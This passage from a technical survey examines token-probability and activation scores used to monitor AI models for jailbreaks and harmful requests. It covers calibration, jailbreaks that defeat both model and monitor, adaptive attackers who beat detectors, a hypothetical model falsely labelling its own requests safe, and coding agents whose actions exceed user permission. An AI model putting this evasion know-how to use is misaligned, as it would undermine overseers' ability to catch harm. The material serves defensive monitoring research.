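The closest evidence on model changes comes from three generations of Qwen in Howard and colleagues' study. These models also differ in size, so they are related models rather than updates to a single one.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused, out of 2,000 | 816 | 957 | 964 |
| Refusals missed by the phrase detector | 20.3% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
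| Threshold on the activation classifier | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The detector's miss rate varied this much even though the researchers had built a separate list of phrases for each model. The last row comes from a small classifier that predicts refusals from activations. For each model, the researchers chose the highest threshold at which the classifier missed at most 0.5% of refusals in their calibration data. This rule gave a threshold four times as high for the oldest model as for the newest. An operator who used the 0.21 threshold on the newest model would miss more refusals than intended.

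### Keeping a monitor up to date

Safe requests are common, so an operator can easily check the false positive rate on a fresh labelled sample. With 1,000 labelled safe requests, the threshold for a 5% rate is roughly the 50th highest score, and the true rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the target. The miss rate is much harder to measure. If one request in a thousand is harmful, reviewers have to label about 100,000 random requests to find 100 harmful ones.

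Reviewers can find harmful requests faster by looking mainly at high scores, but then they learn least about the harmful requests the monitor misses. Suppose they check 3,000 random low-scoring requests and find nothing harmful. The true share of harmful requests among low-scoring ones could still be as high as 0.1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 in every million.

Samples split by language or topic need to be large as well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages in which a monitor had the same 10% error rate. With 100 cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages still differed by 9.2 points on average, by chance. Detecting one language that is truly 10 points worse takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Each type of error needs its own sample of that size.

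**Recalibration after an update.** Before a new version of the model goes live, the operator can run the same labelled prompts through the old and new versions, so that any difference in the scores comes from the model. The operator can then rebuild the list of refusal words, refit the correction, reset the thresholds and retrain any probe, which may need only a few dozen new examples. This check can't reveal problems with requests that are missing from the labelled prompts, so the operator should add recent traffic to them. A customer of a hosted model also needs to know when the model has been updated, which is a reason to request a specific version by name where the provider allows it.

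Alarms on the score distribution need no labeled examples. The system compares this week's scores with those from a reference period and alerts someone if the average, the share flagged or the share sent to a second check has changed. It can also track the probability the model gives to tokens other than the two labels, which should jump if an update changes the label format.

The operator can't determine from such an alarm why the scores moved. The monitor described earlier catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 1% of safe ones. If harmful requests double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the share of requests flagged rises from 1.08% to 1.16%. That share rises by the same amount if harmful requests stay at 0.1% but the false positive rate goes from 1% to 1.08%, perhaps because a film about hackers has come out. The operator can distinguish these two cases only by labeling requests as harmful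 or safe.

The alarm can also miss a new kind of harmful request that gets the same low scores as ordinary traffic, because the distribution hardly changes. Separate alarms for each language and for long inputs help when the problem is confined to one group, since a large drop in Khmer scores would not show up in the total. To find harmful requests that score low in every group, the operator has to rely on random samples of low-scoring traffic, user reports, or a second monitor that makes different mistakes.

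## Does the score survive deliberate attempts to defeat it?

Attackers write prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. A refusal score is poorly suited to detecting these prompts, because a successful jailbreak lowers the refusal probability that the score measures. A label-token score is more likely to detect them because it comes from a separate question, and its published results are good. But few tests of either score involve an attacker who targets the score itself.

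### How one prompt defeats both the model and the monitor

Suppose a model refuses whenever its reply opens with a refusal word, and let $r$ be the total probability of those words. A jailbreak that works nine times out of ten must bring $r$ down to 0.1, so a monitor that raises an alarm when $r$ is above 0.5 will not flag it, and a more effective jailbreak lowers $r$ further. The monitor therefore misses the attacks most likely to get past the refusals it is supposed to back up.

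Safety training adds to the problem because it mainly affects the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that current training changes the model's probabilities for only the first few tokens, and that this shortcut may explain many weaknesses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the shortcut for two common training methods. Once a reply is under way, the model largely keeps its original tendency to continue the preceding text. A first-token refusal score measures probabilities at the positions that training changed most, and a jailbreak has to overcome the training at those same positions.

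Developers can train a model to make its decision before the reply begins. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, the model writes an assessment, then a decision token, before it replies. Training changed the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision token. Overwriting that token made replies safer or less safe, so the token influences the reply. A monitor could read it instead of the reply's first word. *ShallowDefend* argues that this design removes the single point of attack at the start of the reply, but an operator who relied only on the decision token would create another.

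The objection is weaker for label-token scores, because Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower a model's refusal signal without lowering its harmfulness signal. But when the served model also does the labelling, it processes the same deceptive text, so a disguise that hides the harm during answering may also hide it during labelling.

### Traces that a jailbreak may leave behind

A jailbreak has to make refusal unlikely, but not as unlikely as it is for a harmless request. Suppose refusal words have a probability of 0.05 after a jailbreak and 0.001 after a typical harmless request. The model will almost always answer both, but an alarm set at 0.01 would flag only the jailbreak. The refusal score can still detect jailbreaks if real ones leave a gap like this.

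In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces later in the reply, because they had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Their system, SafeProbing, pauses at a random 20% of positions, adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the text so far, and computes how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the average log-probability per token is above −2 (a typical token probability of about 0.14), the system stops the reply and sends a refusal.

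With the original Qwen2.5 7B, the scores of harmful and benign replies overlapped. Checking during the reply instead of only at the end reduced the overlap, but the researchers still fine-tuned a copy of the model to separate the two groups further. When that copy did the scoring, an average of 95.1% of jailbreak prompts failed on Qwen2.5 and 98.2% on Mistral 7B across seven kinds of jailbreak, compared with 31.0% and 12.3% with no defence.

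Part of the result comes from the extra training, so it doesn't show how strong the traces are in an unmodified model. A baseline that had the model assess its own reply reached 80.1% and 93.6%. *SafeDecoding* (2024), an older defence that adjusts the probabilities of the first two tokens using a safer copy of the model, reached only 32.7% and 19.3% in the same tests.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that averaged activations for benign and jailbreak prompts were broadly similar but differed consistently in particular layers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) identified neurons that encode refusal even when the model doesn't refuse. This evidence favours activation probes, because a token score can detect these internal differences only if they change the logits.

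### Temporal Logit Observability

Park and colleagues made the most detailed study of these traces in the logits. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, computes a margin between compliance and refusal at every step $t$ of the reply:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in C_t} z_{i,t} \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in R_t} z_{i,t}$$

$C_t$ holds the ten tokens with the highest logits from a compliance list, and $R_t$ holds the ten highest from a refusal list. A positive margin favours compliance. The software builds the lists by splitting 21 compliance phrases and 26 refusal phrases into tokens, ignoring their order.

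The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B against three families of attack: manipulation over several turns, machine-optimised text, and a reusable template. Each of the 12 model-attack pairs used 60 harmful prompts, and the models always generated the most likely token. Llama Guard 3 classified 285 of the 720 attacks as successful.

The next table shows how well different scores separated successful attacks from failed ones. The crossing time is the first step at which the margin turns negative.

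| Score | AUROC, all 720 attacks together | AUROC, average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Classifier trained on 13 features of the margin | 0.826 | – |

All of these prompts are harmful, so the figures don't show how well the margin separates harmful traffic from ordinary traffic. The crossing time has the best AUROC of the untrained scores when all attacks are pooled, but within a single model-attack combination it does slightly worse on average than refusal keywords. Part of its pooled performance therefore comes from differences between the models and attacks. Every version of the margin performed close to chance for Qwen under machine-optimised text.

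Using the first five tokens, a classifier trained on activations outperformed the margin, with an average AUROC of 0.803 across the four models compared with 0.694. The gap was widest on Mistral (0.796 against 0.634) and almost as wide on Qwen (0.730 against 0.574). The margin correlated strongly with the refusal direction in the activations on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. Park and colleagues attribute this to their fixed word lists, so an operator using the margin on Qwen would probably need a list made for that model.

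The labels are uncertain too. Two of the researchers rated 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After discussion, they still found 108 ambiguous. Llama Guard 3 agreed with them on 77% of the 132 clear cases.

**Early stopping.** The team turned the crossing time into a simple defence. If the margin has not turned negative within five tokens, the system stops the reply and sends a refusal. Combining the results for the four models gives these success rates:

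| Attack family | No defence | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Machine-optimised text | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Reusable template | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| All | 39.6% | 13.1% |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks on any model. It also did little to protect Mistral against machine-optimised text, lowering the attack success rate only from 56.7% to 53.3%.

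The rule raised no false alarms on plain benign questions, so the margin must have turned negative within five tokens on every one of them. A model would normally answer such questions, so a negative margin can't simply mean that the model is about to refuse. It may partly reflect common word fragments in the refusal list, a possibility that Park and colleagues raise and only partly rule out. The margin must also have turned negative early in the successful multi-turn attacks, which would explain why the rule missed them.

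The false alarm rate was far higher, at 46.0%, when the team put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks. So the rule responds partly to the format, and people also write long role-play prompts and templates for innocent reasons. A stricter version, which stops a reply only if the margin before the first token is also below a threshold, reduced these false alarms to 12.6%, but it lowered the attacks' success rate by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. Mistral's false alarm rate stayed at 44.4% even with the stricter rule.

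### Free Jailbreak Detection

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that needs no word list. It flags a prompt if the most likely first token, whatever it is, has a low probability. The researchers had found that, in several models, this probability was lower after a jailbreak than after a benign prompt.

The system widens the gap in two ways. It adds a short positive instruction before the user's message, such as "You are a good Assistant", which tends to raise confidence more on benign prompts, and it applies a temperature chosen on training data. Changing the temperature can reorder the prompts by confidence, as it can with a sum of refusal-word probabilities. In the paper's example, one prompt has logits of 10, 9 and 1 and another has 10, 8 and 8. The second has higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.79 against 0.73), but the first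 does at a temperature of 2 (0.62 against 0.58).

These are the results for one kind of machine-generated jailbreak:

| Served model | AUROC without the instruction | AUROC, full method | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 93.3% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 95.4% | 12.1% |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 81.7% | 19.2% |

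The Vicuna results without the instruction are the clearest evidence for the shared-failure objection. An AUROC of 0.047 means the model was nearly always more confident after a jailbreak than after a benign prompt. These jailbreaks came from a search for prompts that make the model comply. The search didn't target the monitor, but on Vicuna the prompts it found also made the score look safe. An operator couldn't just reverse the score, because the same model had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.66 on handwritten jailbreaks.

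The added instruction repaired most of this, but the false positive rates are too high for an alarm on live traffic. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were jailbreaks, the Llama 2 monitor would catch 93 of them but also flag about 12,800 ordinary requests. The method did better against a different kind of attack on the same model, catching 99.1% of attacks and flagging 2.4% of benign prompts.

The monitor adds almost no computation. A test that normally took 394 seconds took 396 with the monitor, compared with 1,568 for a method that runs ten altered copies of each prompt. But the instruction also changes the answers users receive. The model's win rate on one quality test rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while its score on another fell from 0.5 to 0.4. An operator should therefore check the effect on normal replies before using it.

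Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop in confidence. The jailbreak text may draw the model's attention away from everything else, the model may still be partly resisting the request, or the text may just be unlike anything in the training data. Only the second explanation would make the drop a sign of refusal. If the third is right, the score measures how unusual a prompt is, so it would flag harmless but unusual prompts and miss attacks written in ordinary language.

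### SelfGrader

Zhang and colleagues avoid refusal words by asking for grades. Their main experiments use a scale from 0 to 100, where each number is a single token, and the 0 to 9 scale is for models whose tokenizers split larger numbers. For each of the two questions, how malicious the request is and how benign, the system keeps the most likely fifth of the grades, rescales their probabilities and computes the average grade. It then combines the two averages:

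$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{malicious}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s_{\text{benign}})$$

If a request gets an average of 70 for malicious and 20 for benign, the score is 75. The system blocks anything above 50.

When Llama 3 8B graded the requests sent to it, it let through an average of 2.5% of jailbreak prompts across six attack sets, compared with 70% for Llama Guard and 39% for WildGuard on the same prompts. The share of attacks that ended in a harmful answer fell from 10.0% with no guard to 0.11% with self-grading. These last two figures would make any guard on this model look more effective than it is, because the model already refused most of the attacks without one.

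SelfGrader also blocked 1.9% of benign prompts on average. The rate was zero on maths and coding questions and 6.3% on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that look dangerous. Grading took 0.77 seconds per request, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the model took to reply. It used only 640 MB of extra memory because the grading runs on the model that is already loaded.

Both questions and the worked examples in the prompts turned out to be necessary:

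| Version | Jailbreaks let through | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without worked examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Only the malicious grade | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Only the benign grade | 48.5% | 0.2% |

An operator who simply asks a model to grade a request and reads the logits should therefore not expect the published results. The results also depend on the served model. On Vicuna 13B, which could use only the ten-point scale, 18.5% of jailbreak prompts got through, including 55.2% of a set that people had written by hand and shared online. Even on Llama 3, 11.8% of harmful prompts in Bengali got through.

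Lee and colleagues' method takes the probabilities a model assigns to 500 tokens as the first token of its answer and compares them with those for known harmful requests. They tested it against five kinds of jailbreak on six models. It allowed the fewest or nearly the fewest harmful answers on each model, and it kept working on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, where several other defences failed. They also found that the probabilities of refusal words alone followed very different patterns from one model to another.

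### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

All the detection rates so far come from prompts that someone collected in advance or optimised against the model. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the prompt until it gets past both the model and the monitor. Testing only on fixed prompts can therefore make a weak defence look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each one.

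| Study | Fixed or model-specific attacks | Attacks that adapt to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes | None, outside the study's scope |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, and the monitor failed when the attacker had full access |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Partly, with the direct attack aimed at a single grade |

Chen and colleagues attacked their own method on Vicuna 7B. An attacker with full access to the model and the monitor reduced the AUROC to 0.48, no better than guessing. When the attacker optimised the prompts on a different model, the AUROC was 0.89 or 0.90. They conclude that operators can reduce the risk by keeping the detection method secret. Secrecy may help against someone who makes only a few attempts, but a persistent attacker can still learn from which requests the system blocks.

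SelfGrader did well against three attacks that revise their prompts in response to feedback. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 51.3% to 2.7%. It let through 8.3% of their prompts overall, and 20% of those from the most successful attack.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a search directly against the guard, and none of the resulting prompts got past it. But the search optimized for a higher probability of the grade 0, which means safe in one of the guard's two questions and dangerous in the other. It didn't optimize for a lower combined score, which is what the guard uses to decide, so the result is weak evidence of how the guard would handle an attacker who targets that score.

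A score gives weaker protection when an attacker can observe it or optimise against it, whether it comes from decision tokens, an activation probe or a guard model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) showed this for a detector based on activations. The detector's original evaluation had reported no successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, but it let through up to 53.4% of attacks that took the detector into account.

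The same paper introduces a replacement that was harder to beat. It measures how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction at several layers and positions, and flags patterns that are unusual for harmless prompts. The strongest attacker, with full knowledge of this detector, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. According to the paper, the attacker's two goals conflict because suppressing refusal disturbs the activations, and the detector is designed to detect that disturbance.

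A plain refusal score creates no such conflict, because the change that gets the model to answer also lowers the score. First-token confidence doesn't either, if the attacker makes the model comply with high confidence. A label-token score creates some conflict, because the attacker needs the model to classify the request as harmless when grading it but still respond to its harmful meaning when answering. This is a reason to expect SelfGrader to resist a full adaptive attack better than a refusal score would, but it hasn't yet been tested against one.

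Attacks can also distort a score without causing a misclassification. WildGuard was poorly calibrated on adversarial prompts even though it classified most of them correctly, so operators shouldn't read its scores on suspicious traffic as probabilities.

### When the model itself is the adversary

The attacks above come from users, but a monitor might also have to watch a model with an incentive to mislead it, such as one that has learned to pursue a goal its developer would stop. The argument against relying on decision-token scores in this case is based mostly on how training works.

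In ordinary training on example text, the loss $L$ pushes on the logit of each token $i$ by an amount that depends only on the output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. If that token is "no" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the gradient for its logit is −0.7, and the update raises the logit. The formula doesn't specify the activations, so many different internal changes could produce the same answer. Training therefore shapes the decision tokens more directly than the activations. If a training process rewarded a model for appearing safe, the probabilities of "safe" and "no" would be among the easiest things for that process to change.

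The two kinds of token score would fail differently. A refusal score always matches the chance of a refusal, since the software draws the reply from the same probabilities, but it is uninformative about a model that is going to comply. A label-token score is easier to falsify, because a model can answer "safe" to the monitor's question and then act unsafely. SelfGrader has this weakness by default, because the served model grades requests to itself. A separate guard model would not necessarily share the served model's tendency to answer falsely.

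Limited evidence suggests that activation probes have some advantage against deliberate attempts to defeat them. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that its probing method still worked after fine-tuning had removed a model's safeguards. Training can therefore change what a model says without erasing what a probe detects. However, that fine-tuning taught the model to comply, not to hide anything from a probe. If developers used a probe's score as part of the training signal, the model could learn to produce activations that get a good score from the probe, just as it can learn to say the right words.

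None of these experiments involves a model with a motive to deceive its monitor. Researchers could approximate this case by training a model to give harmful answers while keeping its label-token score low, and checking whether a probe or a separate guard still detects them. The probe should not be used in training, because the experiment would then measure how well the model learned to evade it.

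## How should scores decide what is routed, escalated or audited?

An operator with a usable score still has to choose the value at which the system acts. That choice depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a harmless request and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

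$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as reviewing a harmless one, the threshold for review is a 0.5 probability of harm. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.002, so a request that is 99.7% likely to be harmless is still worth reviewing. Any choice of threshold therefore implies how much worse a miss is than a needless review. Flagging a text whenever a guard model gives "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe" weights the two mistakes equally, which few operators would choose deliberately.

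The formula applies when acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only a share $e$, the threshold becomes $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+e\,C_{FN})$. For example, if a reviewer recognises only half of the harmful requests, the threshold in the example above rises from 0.002 to 0.004.

A threshold this low falls among the scores that calibration studies test least. Suppose a monitor gives 990,000 of a million requests a score of 0.001, but 0.4% of them are harmful. The operator will review none of these requests, although all of them should be reviewed. Yet they add only 0.99 × 0.003, or about 0.3 percentage points, to the expected calibration error (ECE), so the monitor could still look much better calibrated than the guard models, whose average ECEs are around 10%.

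With more than two possible actions, the operator compares the average loss from each. For example, the operator might assign a loss of 500 to missing a harmful request, 1 to a check by a stronger model, and 20 to refusing a harmless request. Suppose the stronger model misses a tenth of harmful requests and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms.

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when $p$ is |
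|---|---|---|
| Let the request through | $500p$ | below 0.002 |
| Escalate to the stronger model | $1+50p$ | between 0.002 and 0.27 |
| Refuse at once | $20(1-p)$ | above 0.27 |

This gives a middle band of cases to escalate, like the one in Google DeepMind's cascade. The content moderation system in *SIRF* (2026) also sorts cases into three groups. A simple model flags content, and a second model then escalates the cases it scores as clearly bad, releases those it scores as clearly fine, and leaves the rest to the original process. The automatic escalations cover about 10% of flagged cases. The second model also has an "undecided" class, which never triggers an automatic action because its scores cluster in the middle and no threshold separates them usefully.

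### When the number of reviews is fixed

A team that can review 1,000 cases a day should review the 1,000 with the highest scores, so it needs scores that rank cases well but not calibrated probabilities.

But the cut-off then moves with the traffic. The team reviews cases that aren't worth the time on a quiet day and skips some it should review during an attack. Calibrated scores would show the operator whether the team is the right size. If the least risky case reviewed each day has a 2% chance of being harmful and the cost rule puts the threshold at 0.2%, adding reviewers would be worth the cost.

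Calibration also matters when some harms are much worse than others, because the operator should then rank cases by probability times severity. A 1% chance of a harm with severity 10,000 ranks above a 50% chance of one with severity 100. If the true probability of the first harm is 0.3%, the order reverses.

When only a few cases can be flagged, only the ranking of the highest-scoring cases matters. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports an exploratory test in which a refusal probe was trained to rank well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Aiming for a 5% rate instead made detection much worse, so this kind of training isn't reliable.

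### Counting the flags

A monitor that catches 43% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, as the best probe did in tests by McKenzie and colleagues, might screen a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 430 | 570 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 10,420 | 989,580 |

Only 4.1% of the flags are correct. If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away 23 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. Human review of the flags, at two minutes each, would take about 350 hours.

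The same monitor does well at choosing cases for a cheap check. If a check costs one unit and always gets the right answer, and a miss costs 500, the total is 295,420, made up of 10,420 for the checks and 285,000 for the 570 misses. Having no monitor would cost 500,000, and checking everything would cost a million. Only 0.06% of the unflagged requests are harmful, which is below the 0.2% threshold, so checking all of them would cost more than it saves. Checking the riskiest of them might still be worthwhile.

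These counts treat each request separately. When a monitor checks the same conversation or task many times, the chance of at least one false alarm grows. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives this chance as $1-(1-a)^n$ for $n$ independent checks, each with a false positive rate of $a$. At 5% per check, about 40% of harmless tasks with ten checks would set off at least one alarm. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the figure is usually lower, but an operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks should measure false alarms per task.

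### Claude Code's auto mode

The commercial system closest to a label-token monitor is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), a second model decides instead.

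Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead unchecked. For other actions, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and answers with a single token: "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the answer is "yes", the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. This second check can reuse nearly all of the first check's computation on the input. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

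| Test | First answer only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step can only add misses, because it rechecks only the actions that the first step flagged. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first step had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

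Whether the second look is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much worse a miss is than a needless block. It lowers the false-alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points but raises the miss rate by 10.4 points. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, it is worth using as long as a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. That threshold is very approximate because the test had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

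A needless block also does fairly little harm here, so the threshold should be low. The agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and usually finds another way, and the system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic's post describes a yes or no answer rather than a probability. Software that picks the likelier of the two words is in effect using a threshold of 0.5 on the label-token score. Anthropic makes the first answer more cautious by telling the model to err on the side of blocking. That works, but nobody can tell in advance how much a change of wording will change the error rates. With the probability of "yes", the operator could choose a false positive rate and set the threshold to match.

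The threshold could also vary with the action. Suppose "yes" gets a probability of 0.3 both for deleting a shared branch of code and for fetching a web page. A yes-or-no answer alone would allow both. With a threshold of 0.05 for irreversible actions and 0.5 for the rest, only the deletion would be checked further. Setting useful thresholds requires scores that are spread out, but many guards give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1.

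Later versions may already do something similar. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions approval thresholds that Claude Code sets for Claude Sonnet 5, the current default classifier, but it isn't clear whether those thresholds apply to a token probability.

### How well does auto mode work now?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But a similar decline could happen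 in any cascade that ends with a person, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms stop looking closely.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, its miss rate on these examples fell from 12% to 7%. The August post has no new figure for the test in which the classifier missed 17%.

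Outside tests have found much higher miss rates. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions never went to the classifier. Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on 128 tasks from the same line of research. The tasks deliberately leave the limits of the user's permission vague. For example, one asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19 of 52 that did not.

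The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Missed: original request | Missed: limits stated | Wrongly blocked: original request | Wrongly blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

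Moving a threshold lowers one kind of error and raises the other, but stating the limits lowered both in this test. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule they broke appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so no score could have reliably separated them from acceptable actions. An operator whose monitor makes many errors of both kinds should check what information the monitor has before adjusting the threshold. However, the limits stated in the test were complete and correct, which users' own instructions often won't be.

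Three rounds of checking the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, so some verdicts must have been close to chance. A probability might have shown which verdicts were uncertain, which a plain yes or no cannot. However, a checker that reasons before answering can give a different answer each time and still be nearly certain of it.

Codex rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. Approving those 16 is reasonable under a rule that weighs potential damage, if the damage really would be small, but it also means the agent can do things the user has ruled out.

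The other result came from replacing Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused all 197 requests for a second look and Claude Code, as Anthropic's documentation confirms, blocks an action when the server returns no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Blocking is the safer default, but an operator should count missing verdicts separately, because a monitor's failures to answer can otherwise be mistaken for strictness.

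### Adding two scores together

In auto mode, the second look replaces the first answer. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to stop jailbreaks that seek help with weapons of mass destruction, keeps both scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe on the served model's activations to check every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

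$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when $z$ is above 0, and the probe gives a logit of 3. If the classifier gives a mildly opposing score of −2, $z$ is 0.75 and the system still refuses. If it gives a strongly opposing score of −5, $z$ is −0.6 and the system lets the reply through. An operator could combine the first and second scores of a label-token cascade in the same way.

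Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computation. The whole system needed about 40 times less computation than running a large classifier on every exchange.

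| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

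A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the previous version. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding one could easily be chance. The final system's refusal rate is also slightly higher than those of the two systems before it.

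A separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts supports adding the scores. The probe's ranking of these attempts correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than a second text classifier's ranking did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the second text classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

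An operator who can't read activations could use a label-token score at the first stage. A refusal score would be unsuitable there because it would let most successful jailbreaks through.

### Routing to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it routed requests on the riskiest subjects to another model instead of refusing them. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the system passed the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said in its announcement that this affected under 5% of sessions. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the classifier, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.3% of requests triggered it.

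A false alarm does less harm when the request is routed to a weaker model than when it is refused, because the user still gets a good answer. Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 500 to a miss, 20 to refusing a harmless request, and 5 to routing one. The threshold is then 0.038 for refusing and 0.010 for routing, so the operator can justify routing many more requests than it could refuse. That fits the deliberately broad classifiers Anthropic used at launch.

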